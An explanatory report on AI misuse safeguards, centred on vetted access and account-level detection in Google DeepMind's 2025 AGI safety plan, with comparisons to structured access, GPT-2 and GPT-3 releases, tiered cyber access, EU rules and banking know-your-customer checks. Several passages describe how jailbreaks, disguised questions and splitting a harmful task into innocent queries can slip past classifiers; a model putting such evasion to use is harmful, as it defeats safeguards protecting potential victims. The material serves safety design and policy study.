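# Vetted access and account-level misuse detection in Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety

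## What Google DeepMind proposed in 2025

With vetted access, an AI developer opens a model's dangerous ability only to users whose identity, trustworthiness and purpose it has checked. With account-level detection, the developer judges whether someone is misusing an account from its whole history and background rather than from one conversation. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included both in a 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sets out how the laboratory hoped to avoid severe harm, meaning incidents grave enough to damage humanity significantly. The laboratory planned for systems that match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and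 thought it plausible that they would exist by 2030.

Vetted access and account-level misuse detection both address a problem with dual-use capabilities, which can serve either protection or attack. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a hospital's software and an extortionist who wants to exploit it may type the same question. A model given only that question must help both or refuse both. The developer may be able to treat them differently if it knows who is asking and what that person has asked over the past months.

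### Misuse, and the aim of blocking access

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm that the developer did not want. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not want. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing it, and structural risks arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper addresses only misuse and misalignment.

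Under the definition, misuse requires that the user intend harm and that the developer not want the system used that way. A student who follows a model's chemical procedure in good faith and injures someone has not misused the model, regardless of how it should have answered. If a criminal takes over a vetted researcher's account, the criminal becomes the user and the case is misuse, even though the researcher was vetted correctly. "Use" also covers modifying and deploying a system, so a thief who runs a copied model on private hardware is misusing it too, but the developer has no account to monitor or close. A company that builds a model for attackers falls outside the definition because its users are doing what the developer wants.

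The aim is to stop threat actors, meaning people who try to use a model to cause harm, from getting "enough access to dangerous capabilities to cause severe harm". The word "enough" makes this aim much easier to meet, because a developer can succeed even if some harmful answers get through, as long as nobody can collect enough of them to cause severe harm.

Shah and colleagues also describe the aim as making improper access "difficult or unappealing", which includes deterrence. Societies prevent deliberate violence partly by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attack, and partly by making it unattractive, through the threat of prison. Capable AI could weaken both. It could give weapons expertise and a large workforce to people who had neither, and help them evade surveillance. An attacker who needs fewer accomplices is also harder to stop, and institutions take time to adapt.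 Shah and colleagues worry mainly about mass persuasion, cyberattacks, biological weapons, and research assistance that can be used for good or harm. In April 2025 they interpreted the early evidence as showing that existing models did not yet meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause severe harm, and they were preparing for later models.

### The layers of defence

The plan against misuse combines several safeguards, on the reasoning that they fail in different ways. Safety post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Capability suppression tries to remove a dangerous ability from the model, or at least make it hard to recover. Monitoring is used to detect threat actors and respond to them. Access restrictions limit who can use the ability, and for what purpose. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them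 can remove many of the other safeguards with a little further training. Societal readiness means using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly patching critical infrastructure. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, then look for weaknesses in these safeguards.

Monitoring and access restrictions matter because the safeguards inside the model are weak. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's refusals, and Shah and colleagues doubt that training can ever make a model fully robust to them. They note that a similar problem in image classifiers remains largely unsolved after a decade of research and more than 9,000 papers. Suppression is no more reliable, since researchers dispute whether any current method truly removes knowledge from a model.

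For monitoring, the paper lists six kinds of evidence that a developer could use:

- the user's prompt
- the model's first response, which the user may never see
- the conversation so far
- the same user's past conversations
- other users' past conversations
- background information about the user

Account-level detection draws on the user's past conversations and background. Much of the detection is done by classifiers, models that score how likely a text or conversation is to be harmful. Human reviewers are a slower option. When a detector flags misuse, the developer can end the conversation, steer the model towards refusing, or quietly switch the user to a weaker model. A stricter detector catches more threat actors but also wrongly flags more legitimate users and requests. If the base rate of malicious users is very low, even an accurate detector may flag mostly innocent people.

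To restrict access, the developer reviews applicants and limits the capability to those it approves. For the review, it writes a policy on which uses justify access, asks each applicant for a statement of intended use, and runs checks similar to a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and how much risk the customer brings. The developer can then enforce its decisions with either a permission check, which confirms that a user has approval before a restricted capability runs, or a separate version of the model for approved users. All of this depends on structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that the developer controls and never hold a copy.

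Vetting and monitoring depend on each other, though the paper puts them under separate headings. In one of the paper's designs, the permission check runs only after a monitor detects that someone is trying to use the restricted capability. Vetting also takes an applicant's past queries into account. After a user is approved, someone still has to check that the user's queries fit the declared purpose. A developer that vetted users well but monitored them poorly would know little about what they did after applying.

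### How much the paper commits to

Google DeepMind proposed very little on vetted access and account-level misuse detection in 2025. Shah and colleagues call their whole approach exploratory, and they write about access restrictions almost entirely in terms of what a developer "could" or "might" do. They describe access control in AI as "still an emerging area" and add that many options probably remain unexplored. They present the permission check and the separate model as options without choosing between them. They do not say how trustworthy a user must be, or how many users a developer should expect to approve. Where safeguards would limit the benefits of AGI, they call for a careful weighing of advantages and drawbacks.

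The paper covers bans even more briefly. It mentions that some developers ban users who violate their usage policies, citing Anthropic as the example, in a passage about penalising people who try to evade monitoring, for instance by jailbreaking or letting unauthorised people into a registered account. Elsewhere it suggests that a developer could restrict users who often trigger its safety monitors. The discussion of access restrictions does not cover how long a ban should last, how a user might appeal, or what to do when a banned user returns under another name.

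The laboratory's public announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), uses firmer language, calling identifying and restricting access to dangerous capabilities "a key element of our strategy". This is not a promise to vet users, because "restricting access" there covers the whole effort against misuse, including the security of model weights, and the same passage describes Google as still exploring its mitigations.

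### How safeguards come into force

Any binding commitments are in a separate document, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which is the company's procedure for deciding when a model needs safeguards against severe risk and whether those safeguards are good enough. Google first published it in May 2024 and issued version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

The procedure is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The misuse CCLs cover three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the cyber level, for instance, if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are set lower, for harm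 that would be significant but not severe. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google updated for the new version, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) present these as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. So far, weapons is the only misuse area with a tracked level.

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close it comes to each CCL. It sets alert thresholds somewhat below the CCLs so that a model should not cross one unnoticed between tests. If a model reaches a misuse CCL, the company develops safeguards and attacks them in tests. It then assesses the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. It considers how well the safeguards work, how often people have attempted such misuse before, how widely it plans to release the model, and what other companies' models already offer.

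When a model reaches a CCL, the assessment must also include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It is easy to argue that a weak model is safe, because it lacks the dangerous capability. That argument no longer holds past a CCL, so the case has to rest on the safeguards. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the model is released, and Google may revise its assessment if incidents occur afterwards.

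Vetting enters this procedure in two places. First, "user verification" and "account moderation" appear in a list of measures that the safeguards "may include", with a footnote to the misuse section of the 2025 paper. The Framework therefore commits Google to an acceptable level of risk, but not to vetting anyone. Second, vetting can limit the scope of a release. Google reasons that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large, public ones, so a release to a short list of approved users is easier to justify than a public release of the same model. Google may also skip the capability tests for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The governance body must then assume that the model has reached the relevant capability level and still judge the risk acceptable, with a safety case if that level is a CCL.

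The weak point is the word "acceptable", for which Google gives no figure. Google concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and it makes the final judgement itself. Still, the two ideas are now more than options on a list. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has separate sections on trusted access and on account enforcement after launch, both under mitigations.

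### The argument in five premises

Shah and colleagues recommend testing a safety case by identifying the assumptions behind the argument that the safeguards suffice, then searching for cases in which those assumptions fail. One assumption they give as an example is that the developer's classifiers detect a user who is seeking information on how to formulate a biological weapon. The case for vetted access and account-level detection can likewise be divided into five premises. These are reconstructed here from the paper's wording, as the paper does not list them itself.

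1. *A developer can separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the model.* The paper's designs all need a line between what everyone may use and what only approved users may. Without one, the developer can only withhold the whole model, and then people lose the harmless abilities too. The authors make this complaint about early schemes that limited a model to a small group of users.

2. *Vetting can tell legitimate users from others.* The paper speaks of validating "identity and trustworthiness", which are different things. An identity document settles who someone is. Whether that person will behave well next month is a prediction, and the evidence for it is thinner.

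3. *The developer can vet enough of the people who need the ability.* Here the paper is vague, promising only that "some users" will benefit. The number matters for safety as well as fairness, because societal readiness relies on defenders having the same tools. If the engineers who maintain a water utility's software never get approval, the restriction has protected the utility from one danger and left it more exposed to another.

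4. *Misuse by anyone who passes or avoids the check shows up in time.* "In time" means before the severe harm, which leaves very different margins in different fields. Someone planning a biological attack may need months of laboratory work after the last useful answer. An intruder with a working exploit may need an afternoon.

5. *The remaining routes cost more than threat actors will pay.* The paper names several such routes, among them jailbreaks, splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, and stealing the weights. Another developer's less guarded model is one more. Its authors admit to a gap in the evidence here: red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but researchers do not yet know how to turn that into an estimate of overall risk.

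Who is harmed depends on which premise fails. If the ability is hard to separate, or if vetting reaches too few people, legitimate users mainly lose out and the developer comes under pressure to loosen the rules. If vetting misjudges people or detection comes late, threat actors get through. Vetting and detection can partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since a developer that catches misuse within minutes can approve applicants on less evidence than one that takes weeks. Nothing makes up for a cheap way around the restrictions, because a threat actor who can get the same help elsewhere for a few dollars has no reason to apply for access.

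## Controlling access to a model, or to one ability within it

Vetting users is only worthwhile if the developer can withhold something from people it has not approved. The simplest option is to withhold the whole model. Developers have tried this since 2019, and the results help explain why Shah and colleagues wanted to restrict single abilities instead.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines the general method, structured access, as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The developer designs this interaction to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user means harm, and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

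Preventing harmful use requires what Shevlane calls use controls. Some of these are in the software, such as a filter on the model's outputs. Others, such as vetted access, are procedural, meaning they are rules about who may use the system and for what. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or leave it in and turn away applicants who plan to use the model for diagnosis.

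Controls on how people use a model do not last if users can alter it, so the developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction. The most important of these is keeping the model on the developer's own servers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing.

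Structured access differs from open release, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone can change them or pass them on. It also differs from secrecy, because outsiders can use the model. In a staged release, the developer puts out weaker versions first and stronger ones later. The developer can stage the release of weights or of access through an interface, but can withdraw only the access.

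Shevlane argues that publishing some of the information about a model and withholding the rest works badly for "how to" knowledge, because users end up knowing either too little to do anything or enough to do whatever they like. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. They worried that it would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, and everyone else had nothing usable.

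One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in whom they admit. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane adds that open release gives each person the freedom to use a technology but no say over how others use it, and that it may mostly help those who are already powerful. Making handcuffs widely available, for example, does not spread the power to arrest people. The first reply is the most important, but it depends on an outside body taking on the job, and under Google's Frontier Safety Framework the body that decides is internal.

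### What the limits on GPT-2 and GPT-3 achieved

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones, for example to write fake news articles. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, a medium version followed in May, a large one in August and an extra-large one in November. OpenAI explained in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. When it released the large version, with 774 million parameters, it wrote that malicious use of that model, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the largest.

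Staging the release delayed the last version by about nine months. When that version came out, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although it had seen some discussion of spam and phishing. This is weak evidence that staging worked. GPT-2's writing may have been too poor to be worth misusing, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as outputs became more reliable.

The delay also did little to stop determined people. CSET notes that several researchers replicated the model in whole or in part during 2019, and that one of them, Connor Leahy, announced a plan to publish the result. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at the risky uses, and anyone could modify a version once it was released.

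Some people at the time valued the release mainly as a precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

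When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers. Invited users reached the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. According to Shevlane, OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, including social media posts, case by case. Companies that built applications on GPT-3 also needed approval. OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. It could monitor the prompts to check whether such a chatbot kept to mathematics.

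OpenAI could now correct its mistakes by changing a rule or cutting off a user, which it could not do with GPT-2. But people with harmless uses also had to wait for approval, the drawback that Shah and colleagues see in such schemes.

Google had already restricted access to one ability within a larger product. Its Cloud Vision service could recognise the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use that feature.

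### Two ways to restrict one ability

Shah and colleagues write "Model[with-X]" for a model that has a dangerous ability X, and "Model[no-X]" for one that lacks it. In their first design, everyone uses Model[with-X], and the system checks for permission when someone tries to use X. In the second, the public gets Model[no-X] and only approved users can use Model[with-X].

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, works out the permission check in more detail. It would run as follows:

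1. With help from experts in the field, the developer sorts sensitive content into categories and chooses a credential for each. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
2. A user sends a request, and the full model starts to answer it.
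3. A classifier checks whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
4. If it does, the system looks up whether the user holds the credential.
5. An approved user gets the answer. Anyone else gets a refusal that explains which credential would unlock it. When the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model answer but log more and review the output before the user sees it.

An identity check of this kind would have a one-time cost of under $2 per user. Shah and colleagues point out that "simple jailbreaking" cannot bypass the check, since it is separate from the model's training to refuse. Talking a model into role-play, for example, does not change the record of who has approval. But the system only consults that record if the classifier flags the request, so an attacker can target the classifier instead. Wybitul warns that classifiers are sometimes less capable than the models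 they monitor, because they have to be fast. If the model can interpret a disguised question but the classifier cannot, the system does not check the user's credentials.

Wybitul's suggested remedy is to move the sensitive knowledge into small "expert modules" inside the model. The developer would first make the model unlearn a subject such as virology, then train a new model from that one, directing everything learned from virology examples into a single module. When a question required virology knowledge, the module would activate, and an outside mechanism would detect this and check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge. Wybitul describes this method as entirely theoretical.

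*No More, No Less*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests a related approach. For each request, a monitor gathers signals, an allocator sets how much "privilege" to grant, and an enforcer limits the computation the model can use to answer. Low privilege makes the model less capable, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the ability. The developer can raise the privilege again for the next request. The experiments suppressed chosen abilities with limited damage to others. If this holds up in large commercial models, one set of weights could serve as both Model[no-X] and Model[with-X], though the developer would still need a way to decide correctly which one each request should get.

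For the second design, Shah and colleagues refer to Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a 2024 essay from an AI safety organisation. Its example is biological weapons:

1. The developer removes biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the training data, and tests that the resulting model knows little about it.
2. It trains a copy of that model further on the removed material.
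3. It offers the copy through a separate endpoint, an address to which software sends requests. Users must submit something like a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price. The price encourages them to use the ordinary model whenever they can, and it helps to pay for monitoring.
4. It continues to monitor the biology endpoint, and may reject queries there that do not look like biology, since those could be disguised.

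The public model does not need a virology detector if its knowledge of virology is really gone. Shah and colleagues set the demanding standard that restoring the ability should be about as expensive as creating it in a model that never had it. Filtering the training data is the most intuitive method, but the developer must classify every document, which is expensive and leads to some errors. Gradient routing, which Wybitul's expert modules would also use, steers what the model learns about a topic into one part of the network that the developer can delete. It tolerates some mislabelled documents, but nobody yet knows how much it would harm a model's general abilities.

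Removing an ability imperfectly still helps if the weights stay private, because outsiders cannot freely retrain the model to restore it. Selling fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, weakens this protection. Web search may weaken it too, since a model can look up a paper that was not in its training data.

Using separate models to control access can also require many versions. If a developer restricts *n* abilities and customers can be approved for any combination of them, it needs up to 2ⁿ versions, or 32 for five abilities. It could reduce this to *n* + 1 by ranking the abilities from least to most sensitive and approving each customer up to a given level. It could also give every approved customer all the restricted abilities, but then a virologist would get hacking abilities too. Wybitul expects "potentially dozens" of variants and considers separate models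 impractical for that reason.

| | Permission check | Separate endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | Full model | Model without the ability |
| What has to work | Noticing restricted requests | Removing the ability |
| Main cost | Classifying every answer | Training and maintaining extra models |
| To restrict something new | Add a category and update the classifier | Filter or unlearn again, then retest |
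| If someone jailbreaks the public version | They get the ability if they also fool the classifier | They gain little, if the ability is really gone |

### One request through both designs

Suppose a security engineer at a hospital and an extortionist both ask for a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in, in this case a known flaw in a file-transfer program. The engineer wants to check whether the hospital's server is vulnerable and whether the patch has fixed the flaw.

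Under the permission check, the model starts to write the exploit, the classifier detects it, and the system finds that neither user has approval. It refuses both requests and invites both users to apply. The engineer applies, but the extortionist asks which function the patch changed, then what kind of input reaches that function, then what happens in memory when the input is too long. Programmers ask such questions every day, so including them in the restricted category would trigger identity checks during ordinary debugging. Leaving them out may let the extortionist assemble the exploit from unrestricted answers.

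Wybitul proposes closing this gap by refusing borderline requests by default, so that an attacker would need real credentials rather than clever wording. This seems tolerable in virology, where few people ask such questions, but in programming it would affect a large part of what people use these models for.

To offer a separate endpoint for cyber, the developer would first have to decide what to remove from the public model so that it cannot write exploits. Writing exploits requires reading unfamiliar code, tracing what a program does with memory and knowing network protocols, and a good coding assistant needs all of these skills. Redwood Research concludes that the main model will probably be capable of cybercrime whatever the developer does, and that a separate endpoint is therefore an option for biology but not for cyber.

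The developer can still give approved users a second version that refuses less. But the public version then has the ability too, and only its refusals and the classifiers stop the extortionist from using it. This is closer to a permission check than to the second design, except that the check happens at login.

Redwood Research tolerates more harmful queries getting through for cyber than for biology, because a catastrophic biological attack might take only hundreds of queries. It suggests that keeping cybercrime damage below $100 million might only require limiting harmful queries to 100,000, or about $1,000 of damage per query. This estimate assumes that models mainly make hackers' labour cheaper, which holds only while models are not "massively superhuman" at hacking. The assumption is reasonable for exploits of known flaws, which defenders can patch. It is much less reasonable when a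 model can find serious flaws that nobody knew about, because a single answer could then do far more than $1,000 of damage.

### Deciding who gets what

Neither design settles which users should have the ability. Differential access, a strategy developed in 2025 for models with advanced cyber capabilities, starts with that question. It aims to shape access so that defenders gain more than attackers do. The developer grades the model's skill in several areas of cybersecurity, on a scale from none up to that of a well-resourced state, and goes by the highest grade. It then chooses among three approaches, which it can also mix:

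- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk abilities. The developer makes them widely available, sometimes as open weights, and may encourage defenders to adopt them with discounts or early access.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk and some higher-risk abilities. The developer checks who its customers are and gives different groups different levels of access.
- **Deny by Default**, for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a criminal group operate like a state. Only a few selected defenders get access, under close monitoring.

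Manage Access might look like this:

| Tier | Example users | Example of access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of major operating systems, large security vendors, software suppliers | Full model with minimal safeguards and extra tools |
| 2 | Smaller security vendors, start-ups, security researchers | Exploits that demonstrate a flaw, but no detailed plan to attack a named target |
| 3 | Everyone else | Ordinary model, with safeguards on dual-use cyber abilities |

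An exploit for a known flaw is therefore available only to the first two tiers. The hospital's engineer may well be in the third, because a hospital is neither a security company nor a research group. Hospitals, schools and water utilities are attractive targets with little money or expertise for security, and strict tiers can widen the gap between them and richer organisations. Differential access is meant to help them indirectly. An approved security company can test the hospital's server as a service, without the hospital handling the model itself. This is sensible, but it helps only hospitals that can afford the service or find someone to subsidise it.

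Restricting access too tightly also weakens security. Some attackers will steal a comparable model, build one or use an open model that is slightly less capable. If defenders have not been able to use similar tools to find and fix flaws by then, they will be worse off than before.

Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to make these decisions instead of developers. They propose three tiers of AI systems, with the public bodies defining each tier and governing access to it. Tier 1, "AI for Learning", consists of deliberately limited models with open weights, which people may use anonymously. Tier 2, "AI for Exploration", serves research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is "Full-Scale Frontier AI", which vetted organisations would reach only through structured access, with full records of who used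 it.

Toh and Jain assign a system to the highest tier that any of four measures points to:

*T* = max(*T*_C, *T*_A, *T*_D, *T*_S)

Here C is capability, A is how autonomously the system acts, D is how serious the consequences are in its field, and S combines its declared purpose with its safety record. A company cannot lower a powerful model's tier by declaring it educational. Toh and Jain also limit the breadth of access, *X*, which runs from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously). *X* may not exceed a ceiling, *B*(C, A, D, S), which never rises as capability, autonomy or consequences increase and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. Toh and Jain do not estimate *B*, and their curves are only illustrative.

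This tiered model is poorly suited to restricting one dangerous ability because it assigns tiers to whole systems. A general-purpose chatbot that can write dangerous exploits belongs in Tier 3, and so does its help with letters and homework. Read strictly, the rule would leave the general public with only weaker chatbots. The GPT-3 arrangement had the same drawback on a much smaller scale. Fixing the problem would require a separate *X* for each ability, and therefore one of the two designs above.

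Toh and Jain concede that their framework is not a technical mechanism, that it concentrates frontier capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish weights anyway. Its main contribution concerns who decides on access, a choice Shah and colleagues leave to the developer.

### The EU's Code of Practice

European law does not currently settle that question either. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice offers them a way to comply. The European Commission describes the Code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs drafted it on the assumption that there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

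The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, gives eight examples of safety measures under Measure 5.1. Only the fourth mentions vetted users. It suggests staging access to a model, "e.g. by limiting API access to vetted users", by expanding access gradually as monitoring results come in, or by not publishing the weights at first. Measure 5.1 requires only "appropriate" measures that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks, so a company can comply without vetting anyone.

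The example is also about access to a whole model. The chapter's recitals, its introductory statements of principle, come closer to addressing restrictions on one ability. They encourage methods that reduce a risk while keeping the benefits, such as limiting biological weapons risk without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. They also acknowledge that targeting risks this precisely takes more technical effort.

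Two other provisions could matter more in practice. A company must tell the EU's AI Office which versions of a model it offers and how their risks and safeguards differ, so a developer with one version for the public and another for approved users would have to explain both. According to the recitals, appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". If vetted access becomes normal among leading developers, a company without it may struggle more to defend its measures as appropriate.

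### When useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

All of these schemes rely on the first of the five premises, that a developer can separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the model. The main objection is that the same knowledge often serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, which leaves nothing separate to restrict. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist of concepts that harmless work also needs. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example of a model that cannot produce violent content and so cannot help someone analyse violent fiction. GovAI still thinks that even fairly blunt restrictions can be justified when the possible harm is severe enough to outweigh the loss of legitimate use, which means the separation does not have to be clean.

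Wybitul roughly estimates that a system so badly tuned that it required verification for every pathogen-related query would affect about 0.85% of queries, based on Anthropic's data about how people use its models. For comparison, one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses around 0.5%. The 0.85% figure probably understates the burden, because the share of people who ask at least one such question in a year may be larger than the share of queries. The affected queries may also be among the most valuable, since many would come from doctors and biologists. But the figure is small enough to suggest that the premise roughly holds for pathogen biology. There is some support in chemistry too, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the ingredients of chemical weapons alongside the weapons themselves.

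The premise is much weaker for software, because developers cannot remove the ability to write exploits without damaging ordinary programming. They have to distinguish between requests instead. The second tier of differential access distinguishes demonstrating a flaw from planning an attack on a named target. That distinction depends more on the user's intent than on the model's knowledge, so vetting and monitoring matter more.

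Language models also bring back a problem that structured access was supposed to solve. Shevlane's method lets people use a tool without giving them the information behind it, but when the tool's output is itself "how to" information, the user keeps it. Once the hospital's engineer has the exploit, anyone can copy the file, and closing the engineer's account will not retrieve it. For the most dangerous outputs, a developer could run the test itself and tell the hospital only whether its server is vulnerable.

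## What vetting can establish about a user

If a developer cannot separate a dangerous ability from a useful one, as with writing exploits, it has to distinguish between users instead. Vetting a user involves four questions: who they are, what institution backs them, what they want the ability for, and whether they will keep to that purpose. The evidence is good for identity and gets weaker with each question after it.

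### Four questions

A developer can establish an applicant's identity by comparing a government-issued document with their face, or by relying on a bank or employer that has already done so. A successful check ties the account to a person the police can find and the developer can recognise later. It provides almost no evidence of intent, because someone planning a first crime may well have a valid passport.

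Company registers, a website's domain and a work email address can show that an institution exists and that the applicant has access to an email account there, but not whether the institution knows about the application or would support it. A registered institution may also exist only on paper, a problem banks have struggled with for decades.

The main evidence of an applicant's purpose is usually what the applicant says. The developer can test whether the story is consistent by checking that the work needs the requested ability and that the applicant has the training for it. Sometimes a third party, such as a supervisor or a client, can confirm the story. But a careful liar can tell a consistent story, and an honest researcher's plans may change after a surprising result.

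Vetting can provide only indirect evidence about a user's future conduct. A clean record suggests that the user has behaved so far, and a professional licence or a contract with penalties gives them something to lose. None of these helps if someone steals the account.

The facts established by vetting also go out of date at different speeds. A passport check stays valid for years, but an affiliation ends when the user changes jobs, and a purpose ends with the project. If a developer reviews someone once and grants access for a year, by the end of that year it may know little beyond the user's identity.

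### The review process in the 2025 paper

Shah and colleagues divide the review into a policy on uses and a policy on users. To write the policy on uses, the developer models how attackers could exploit the ability and weighs drawbacks against benefits. The idea of a statement of intended use comes from academic research, where many institutions require scientists doing dual-use work to submit their protocols to a committee called an Institutional Review Entity.

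Such a committee has advantages over an AI developer. It belongs to the researcher's own institution, so it can talk to colleagues and visit the laboratory. A protocol also sets out the planned procedures, so other people can notice departures from it. A developer may have only two sentences from a stranger, and "security testing" could describe nearly anything a hacker does. A statement is much more useful if it is specific enough to turn out false, for example if it names the server to be tested, the hospital that owns it, and an end date in late March. Reviewers can check these details before they approve the request, and monitors can later compare them with the user's queries.

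An approved user could undermine the policy by fine-tuning the model to do something nobody reviewed. Shah and colleagues suggest that users submit their dataset to an internal team, which would train the model and test the result before handing it over.

The user policy borrows from banks. An AI developer could ask for a government-issued identity document, check lists of known terrorists, search the media, and look through the applicant's past queries. For higher-risk customers, banks may also demand a full list of an organisation's beneficial owners, the real people who own or control it. These checks answer different questions:

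| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The applicant's legal name | What the applicant intends |
| Terrorist lists | That someone already suspects the applicant | Anything about people not on a list |
| Media search | Reported links to crime | Unreported conduct |
| List of beneficial owners | Who controls the organisation | Which employees will use the model |
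| Past queries | How the applicant has used this account | What they did on other accounts or models |
| Statement of intended use | What the applicant has agreed to do | Whether the statement is true |

Past queries are the most promising evidence, because they bear on purpose and conduct, and a developer may have months of them. Shah and colleagues would use them to judge an applicant's "overall track record of safe queries" and the likelihood that the person would try to undermine safeguards. But people apply because they need something the model refuses. If reviewers only counted refusals, a security engineer who had been refused ten times over exploit questions would look worse than an attacker who kept a second account for harmless questions. Reviewers would have to read the refused queries, and new customers have no query history to review.

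### Know-your-customer checks in banking

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects banks to take a "risk-based approach", estimating how risky each customer is and examining the riskier ones more closely. An AI developer deciding which users to trust would have to make similar judgements.

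Shell companies make vetting difficult. They have no real business but can still hold bank accounts, so a criminal can hide behind one unless somebody records who owns it. The firms that set up and sell companies are partly responsible for keeping that record. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how often these firms do so.

The three political scientists invented 21 consultants who each wanted to buy a shell company. Posing as these consultants, they emailed firms to ask what a company would cost and which identity documents the buyer would need. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries and assigned the customer profiles at random. The baseline consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. A second version came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country associated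 with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo document, and 22% asked for no identification at all. The table gives the results for four profiles in the international sample, which included only 63 US firms:

| Customer profile | Emails | No ID required | Some ID, not certified | Certified photo ID | Refused | No reply |
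|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk country | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offer to pay extra | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Firms ignored the riskier customers more often, so some were probably screening them out by not replying. But the firms that did reply barely changed what they required. About a third of them required certified documents, whether the customer looked harmless, corrupt or linked to terrorism. On average, a customer in the international sample had to write to about 12 firms to get one offer of an untraceable company.

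The results varied greatly by place. In a separate US sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents. Firms in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries, and several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect compliance. Many countries, including the United States, did not license them. Sharman (2014), in a blog post also called *Global Shell Games*, added that a country's compliance bore almost no relation to its FATF rating. This suggests that identity checks can work when someone supervises the firms, and that having a written rule is poor evidence of compliance.

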